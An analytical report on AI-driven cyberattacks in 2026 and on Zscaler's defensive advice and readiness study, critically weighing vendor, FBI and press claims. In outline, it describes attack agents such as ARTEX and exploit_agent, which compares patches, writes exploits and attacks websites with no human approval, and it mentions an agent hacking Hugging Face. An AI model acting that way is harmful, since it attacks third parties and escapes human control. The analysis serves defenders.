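In *ARTEX Intrusions*, Huntress, a security company that investigated several cases, describes more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. An ordinary script can run commands faster, but it follows a fixed list. The AI agents in these cases can read the result of a command and change their approach, which used to require a person at the keyboard.

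Faster attacks can be easier to detect. Markovic quotes Google's view that the tools "trade stealth for velocity", and Huntress also found ARTEX noisy. If an agent reaches a company's data in three hours but sets off an alarm in the first ten minutes, a security team on duty has time to stop it, whereas a slower, quieter intruder might have succeeded. The alarm doesn't help a company where nobody reads it until morning.

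The FBI links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also says an attack on users of ConnectWise Cloud Backup "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the copy of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), posted six days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins" instead. The FBI seems to have revised the text, and the later claim is far weaker because all of those attempts could have failed.

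### An agent that turned patches into attacks

In its November report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the most automated system it had yet seen criminals use. Its analysts found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server that its operators had left open to the internet. Otto and Markovic describe how it worked:

1. It monitored the code of popular web applications for new patches.
2. When a patch came out, AI agents compared the code before and after. A patch shows where the flaw was: if the new version checks the length of a password and the old one didn't, an overlong password may break the old one.
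3. The agents wrote an exploit for the flaw.
4. They ran it against websites without waiting for anyone's approval.

Skilled attackers have long studied patches this way by hand. Automating the work lets one operator cover many applications at once, including some too obscure to be worth a person's time. The system could only attack websites that hadn't yet installed the patch.

The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in Russian suggest the operators speak Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a country.

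Otto describes the operation as the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. Google, as he quotes it, makes the narrower claim that the attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server had separate scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing webshells, which are small programs for controlling a hacked website. If people ran those scripts, AI automated the break-in but not everything that followed. exploit_agent is also labeled a "pilot" in one comment, so its operators may have regarded it as an experiment.

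The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* wrongly states that no known AI model could previously carry out cyberattacks without human input. An OpenAI agent had already hacked the development platform Hugging Face that summer. Google's case was new because criminals had set up such a system on purpose.

Otto doesn't report the time between a patch and the first attack, so the case can't show how much exploit_agent shortened the interval from disclosure to exploitation. Otto also gives no success rate, which matters just as much because many of the AI-written PHP exploits failed.

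### Did Zscaler's prediction come true?

Zscaler predicted in January that attackers would use AI agents to carry out attacks in 2026. By then, Anthropic had already reported such a campaign. Attackers were using agents in real intrusions by the second quarter, and by November Google had seen both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with them. In 2026, tools for such attacks also became available for anyone to download.

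Desai's phrase "autonomous, machine-speed attacks" fits less well. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning from December, describes a broader shift towards "largely automated" attacks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Only exploit_agent is known to have found a flaw and exploited it with nobody involved.

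It is much less clear how common agent-run attacks are. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that "all threat actors" can be assumed to use AI in some capacity, but that includes criminals who only ask a chatbot to fix the spelling in an email. The FBI's December warning gives no count of incidents. ThreatRoundup reports that CISA has responded to cases at federal, state and local bodies, which shows that the problem is widespread but not what share of break-ins involve agents.

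The number of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet gives a rough idea of the tool's spread. Researchers found more than 1,600 in early November. A broader count, covering June to late November, was 8,427. About 90% of those first appeared after the developer took the software down on 8 October, so removing it didn't stop people from using it. However, some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and neither count includes panels that attackers have hidden properly.

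Investigators will also find careless attackers more easily. One of the FBI's suggested signs of ARTEX is the word "artex" in the label a program sends with its web requests, which an attacker can change in seconds. Counts based on such traces will miss the more careful users, just as emojis in code reveal only some AI-written malware.

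## What defences Zscaler recommends and how well they are supported

Zscaler's January report ends with a checklist of nine measures for using AI safely. Three of them are regular policy updates, human review in regulated work, and security controls throughout the development of a company's own AI. The other six apply to almost any company that uses AI:

| Measure | Risk it reduces | What it misses | Does it need a product like Zscaler's? |
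| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory of AI tools and features | Data going to vendors nobody has vetted | Stops no attack by itself; soon out of date | No, though traffic records help |
| Switching off AI defaults until reviewed | Ways in that arrive with a software update | Tools that staff add themselves | No, if the application has an off switch |
| Least-privilege access | Damage from a stolen account or a misled assistant | Misuse of access the user really needs | No, but it helps with many applications |
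| Inspection of prompts and answers | Accidental leaks and some prompt injection | Personal phones; traffic between vendors' servers | Yes, from Zscaler or a competitor |
| Checks on where models come from | Tampered model files | Flaws in genuine models | No |
| Repeated red teaming | Unknown weaknesses in the company's own AI | Anything the tests don't cover | No; free tools exist |

Zscaler sells products for most of the defences it recommends. Its AI Security Suite, for example, includes automated red teaming and protection for AI applications while they run, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

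An inventory of AI tools can start with purchase records, staff logins and traffic logs. These will show a standalone tool such as ChatGPT but not AI features built into other software, so someone also has to ask vendors or check that software's settings.

Switching off features that are on by default is probably the easiest measure. An administrator disables a new feature, finds out what it can read and where it sends text, and then decides whether staff should have it. A company that had Microsoft 365 Copilot switched off was not exposed to EchoLeak. The main drawback is that staff go without useful features until the review is done.

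Inspection uses DLP rules to check what an employee types, and other filters to look for prompt injection or harmful content in what the AI tool returns. The checkpoint can't read text that a business application's servers pass directly to a model, so inspection is a weak defence against attacks on embedded AI.

A company can check a model's origin by recording who published it and comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the publisher provides. Refusing models from unknown publishers would have kept out a stranger's malicious Keras file, but it would not help if an attacker had taken over a trusted publisher's account.

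Red teaming needs repeating because a fix can fail. Desai gave Witts (2026) an example in *Frontier AI Models Are Collapsing The Exploit Window, Zscaler Warns*. Zscaler had AI models look for flaws in its code and write patches for them. When the team applied a patch and ran the model again, the model got past its own patch three times out of five. It took two or three rounds to get a patch that worked. These were flaws in ordinary software, but a new chatbot filter could fail in the same way.

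### Zero trust and one stolen account

Suppose an attacker steals a bookkeeper's password. In an older design, staff who work from home connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which puts their laptop on the company's internal network. The attacker logs in once and can then look around for databases and file servers, much as if sitting in the office. With zero trust, the attack might go like this:

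1. The attacker logs in from an unknown laptop. The system checks the device as well as the password, and refuses.
2. The attacker infects the bookkeeper's own laptop and tries again from there. This works, but the system connects the laptop only to email and the accounting software. Other applications stay hidden.
3. The attacker asks for the engineers' source code. The system checks this request separately, refuses it and records it.
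4. After a few hours the login expires, and the attacker has to pass the checks again.

Zero trust limits the damage from a stolen account but doesn't remove it. An attacker who steals a bookkeeper's account can still take the company's financial records or pay a false invoice, because the bookkeeper's job requires that access. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Report*, an August 2026 blog post, claims that zero trust makes lateral movement, or spreading from one system to another, "mathematically impossible". That would be true only if no account could open more than one system.

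Many companies also configure zero trust badly and lose much of its benefit. In Zscaler's *Frontier AI Readiness Report* (2026), 64% of organisations with this kind of access system relied heavily on wildcards. A wildcard rule such as "*.example.com" lets a user reach every application whose address ends that way, so the administrator doesn't have to list them. At one organisation, 195 wildcards opened more than 108,000 applications, an average of about 550 each. Several organisations had also set logins never to expire.

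AI agents make careful permissions more important. Dhawal Sharma, who leads AI security at Zscaler, told Witts that an agent set up for one task often inherits all the access of the person who created it, and can create more agents with the same access. The bookkeeper's invoice agent should have its own identity, with permission only to read invoices.

### How the advice compares with official guidance

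Government agencies also recommend limiting AI agents' access. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) released joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies advise companies never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

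Zscaler is more permissive than the agencies. In its January report, it predicts that companies with strong inline controls will adopt AI faster than those that have to restrict it. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the agencies' advice to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A company that followed this advice would probably keep an agent out of its payroll system for now, even with Zscaler's products in place.

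The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which Zscaler describes as the American baseline. It includes much of what is in the checklist, such as an inventory of AI systems, regular testing and checks on suppliers, but leaves the choice of tools to the company. Zscaler sells a feature that maps its controls to the framework, which can help with an audit but doesn't show that the controls work.

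The agencies have no security products to sell, so their agreement is good support for inventories, limited access and testing. But it is still expert judgement, and doesn't show how many break-ins each measure would prevent.

### The readiness study

In the first half of 2026, Zscaler scored organisations on how well they could withstand an attack run by an advanced AI model. The average was 37 out of 100, and scores ranged from 17 to 60. Zscaler wrote the scale, and every part of it matches something the company sells:

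| Part of the score | Points | Zscaler's matching product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding systems from attackers | 25 | Zscaler Private Access |
| Limiting how far an intruder can spread | 25 | Zscaler Private Access |
| Governing AI use | 20 | AI Asset Management and AI access controls |
| Protecting data | 20 | Inline inspection and DLP |
| Decoys | 10 | Zscaler Deception |

The score leaves out incident response and the software that detects intruders on individual computers, so a company would get no credit for being able to remove an intruder within an hour. It also leaves out the security of the system that checks staff logins, which is odd because Zscaler expects stolen identities to become the main way for intruders to spread.

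Zscaler doesn't compare the scores with actual breaches, so it's unclear whether a company with 60 points is safer than one with 37. It says companies can reach 73 to 98 points within 90 days, mostly by switching on controls they already own. Its three case studies describe each company's starting position and the work it has begun, but give no later scores.

AI governance scored lowest, averaging 2.1 out of 20, with no organisation above 3. On the other parts, the average organisation earned about 44% of the available points ((37 − 2.1) ÷ 80). Zscaler concludes that AI governance is at "year zero" everywhere because no organisation had "identity-based authentication" for its AI. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because Akamai found that 91% of conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot ran through company accounts, which require a login. Zscaler may mean that every organisation had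 at least one AI system without a proper login, which would be a real but much narrower weakness.

Written policies are more common than "year zero" suggests. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 professionals in security, audit and related fields. It found that 38% had a formal AI policy at work, up from 28% a year earlier, while 25% had no active policy. Both results could be right, because a company can have a written policy and still leave a chatbot exposed without a login page.

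The organisations inspected about 36% of their encrypted traffic on average, with a range of 0.4% to 68.1%. Zscaler says none reached the 70% needed for its controls to work properly. It set that threshold itself and doesn't explain why it chose 70%. At least one organisation would have passed a threshold of 65%.

DLP software works only on decrypted traffic, so if other Zscaler customers inspect a share close to the 36% average, the 410 million ChatGPT violations in Zscaler's January figures could leave out a lot of sensitive data. Customers may inspect AI sites more often than other sites, though, and Zscaler doesn't give a separate rate for AI sites.

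The study's most useful findings don't depend on the scoring. About nine in ten organisations had VPN equipment that anyone on the internet could try to attack. Zscaler also probed internet-facing systems and confirmed that more than a third of organisations had flaws that criminals were already known to exploit. eSecurity Planet reported this share as 53%, but in the full study 53% is the share of organisations that received advice about such flaws. Patching these flaws is worthwhile whether or not the attacker uses AI.

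### Did AI models attack real companies?

eSecurity Planet reported in July that Zscaler had used advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI to assess "dozens of real enterprise environments". Zscaler's August post says it assessed hundreds, and that it used the models in simulations and did not run them directly on any live company data except its own.

The press version probably came from Zscaler. *90 Days With Frontier AI*, a webinar page, opens with the company's access to the models and then describes assessments of "dozens of leading enterprises", done as an attacker would do them. A reader could easily conclude that the models did the attacking.

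According to the full study, Zscaler let the AI models attack its own systems and used what it learned to design an assessment. It then scanned the other companies' internet-facing systems and reviewed their security settings. An "Opus engine" checked the results and removed an average of 84% of the possible problems. The name suggests Anthropic's Claude Opus, which Zscaler used elsewhere in the study. AI therefore seems to have analysed data about the other companies, but there is no evidence that it broke into their systems.

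"Dozens" is also more plausible than "hundreds". Zscaler lists the share of organisations in each of 12 industries, using only six different values: 3%, 5%, 8%, 11%, 13% and 16%. These match the rounded percentages for one to six companies out of 38. A sample of hundreds would probably have produced some values in between, such as 4% or 9%. Two other figures also fit a sample of 38. The share in the Fortune 500, 32%, would be 12 companies, and 53% would be 20.

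A sample of 38 companies doesn't fit all the figures. The industry counts add up to 39, so one company may appear twice. Three other percentages in the study (15%, 64% and 91%) don't fit 38 but do fit 33, which might be the number of organisations whose settings Zscaler could review. The percentages look like results from a few dozen organisations, although Zscaler may have assessed hundreds and published figures for a smaller group.

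Zscaler also describes a seven-step attack, from a flawed VPN to stolen data. It says it "validated" the sequence across the assessed environments, but then says only that it observed every component, so the attack may combine weaknesses from different companies. Next to "Total time from initial scan to exfiltration", Zscaler gives the 16-minute median from its separate tests of AI systems. Zscaler did not report timing the whole attack.

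### "Fight AI with AI" or "architecture beats AI"?

In February, Desai told ITPro that "you have to use AI to fight AI driven attacks", and recommended AI for detecting phishing, malware, command and control, and data theft. By August, Zscaler's slogan was "Architecture beats AI". The company argued in a post that trying to detect and respond to a machine-speed attack in real time is "a losing battle", and that companies should remove the paths an attacker could take.

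As slogans, these conflict. Zscaler's practical advice changed much less:

- **January:** Desai tells companies, in Zscaler's press release, to "fight AI with AI" by deploying a zero trust architecture.
- **April:** Zscaler joins an OpenAI programme to use a cybersecurity model in its products, according to SiliconANGLE's *How Zscaler and OpenAI turn zero-trust security into an AI accelerator* (2026). Five days later, Zscaler (2026) publishes a statement titled "AI Can't Breach What It Can't Find".
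- **May:** Zscaler's *When the Scanner Starts Thinking* recommends combining advanced AI with strong architecture.
- **August:** Desai's advice to Witts includes both zero trust and AI-driven red teaming.
- **November:** Zscaler (2026) announces that it has built Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 into a product that looks for attack paths.

Zscaler has sold both kinds of defence, hiding systems and detecting attacks, throughout the year, and the two work well together. Suppose a company has ten exposed systems, an attacker tries each one, and detection stops 90% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting into at least one system (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Hiding eight of the systems cuts that chance to 19%. Improving detection to 98% without hiding any cuts it to 18%, and doing both cuts it to 4%.

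Removing a path works however fast or clever the attacker is. But a company can't hide everything. An online shop, for example, has to accept visits from strangers. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) distinguishes between reducing what attackers can reach and securing what has to stay accessible. Like Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks recommends its own product for the job.

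The claim that real-time detection is a losing battle is too strong. Huntress found that the AI attack tool ARTEX generates a lot of noticeable activity, which gives defenders a chance to catch it. Witts also reports that decoys, which are a form of detection, performed better than any other control in Zscaler's own exercises with advanced models. A decoy might be a fake payroll server that no employee has any reason to open, so a visit to it is a strong sign of an intruder, and the software can cut off that user's access at once.

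An AI agent that tries many paths is more likely to touch a decoy than a cautious human is. Zscaler gives no figures for how well decoys worked, and attackers may learn to recognise them. Still, Zscaler found decoys the most effective control, so it is strange that they earn only 10 of the 100 points in its readiness score. Outside Zscaler, the Cloud Security Alliance included decoys in a list of 11 priority actions. More than 250 security chiefs endorsed the list, according to Zscaler's *The CSA Mythos Response*, a sales document.

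The best evidence for using AI in defence is for finding flaws before attackers do. Zscaler says the models it tested in May found twice as many serious flaws as its older methods, in half the time. But the models needed guidance. Without background information they exaggerated how serious the flaws were, and when the team showed them examples of earlier flaws, they stopped looking for new kinds. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also reported in May that users might need a lot of expertise to get good results. Newer models may need less help, but a small company with no security staff would probably gain more from closing an exposed VPN than from running its own AI tests.

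### What the defences cost

Inspection has the clearest drawbacks. Decrypting traffic to look for company secrets can also expose an employee's private messages. Exempting banking and healthcare sites helps, but it doesn't protect an employee who may ask a chatbot about an illness. The inspection checkpoint is also an attractive target because it handles readable text from a whole company, the same reason Zscaler gives for AI providers being attractive targets.

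Decryption also breaks software, and Zscaler tells companies that raise inspection to 70% to expect two to four weeks of "application breakage" and to assign extra helpdesk staff. The readiness study gives inconsistent advice on how much traffic to inspect, recommending all of it by default with narrow exceptions but then saying inspection should be "risk-based, not universal". A company worried mainly about AI could sensibly start with AI sites, which would cover the prompts staff type into known chatbots while breaking fewer other applications.

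More monitoring produces more alerts, and AI tools already set off many harmless ones. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analysed about 73,000 alerts triggered by companies' own use of AI. It classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% (roughly 4,200) as real risks and 0.02% (roughly 15) as real attacks. If each alert took ten minutes to check by hand, a security team would spend about 800 hours for every real attack it found.

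These alerts, which are separate from false alarms caused by inspecting prompts, made up only 0.43% of all security alerts, but their number rose almost eightfold between February and June. Many came from coding agents that read stored passwords or opened network connections as part of legitimate work, as an intruder would. A company can reduce needless alerts by listing its approved agents in its security software, which requires an up-to-date inventory. It should still check what those agents do, because an attacker could take one over.

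Buying every defence from one vendor is convenient but creates dependence. Sharma told Witts that a single platform saves customers from buying six or eight products, and fewer products can mean fewer gaps between them. But if all web traffic passes through one vendor's systems, an outage can stop staff from working, and a flaw can weaken several defences at once. In CRN's *Zscaler CEO On Why Zero Trust Is The Real ‘Foundation’*, Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, says its network connectivity is "not trivial to replicate". He means this as a strength, but it also makes Zscaler harder to replace if the price goes up. Customers can keep some independence by storing their AI inventory and access rules in a format that other vendors' software can use.
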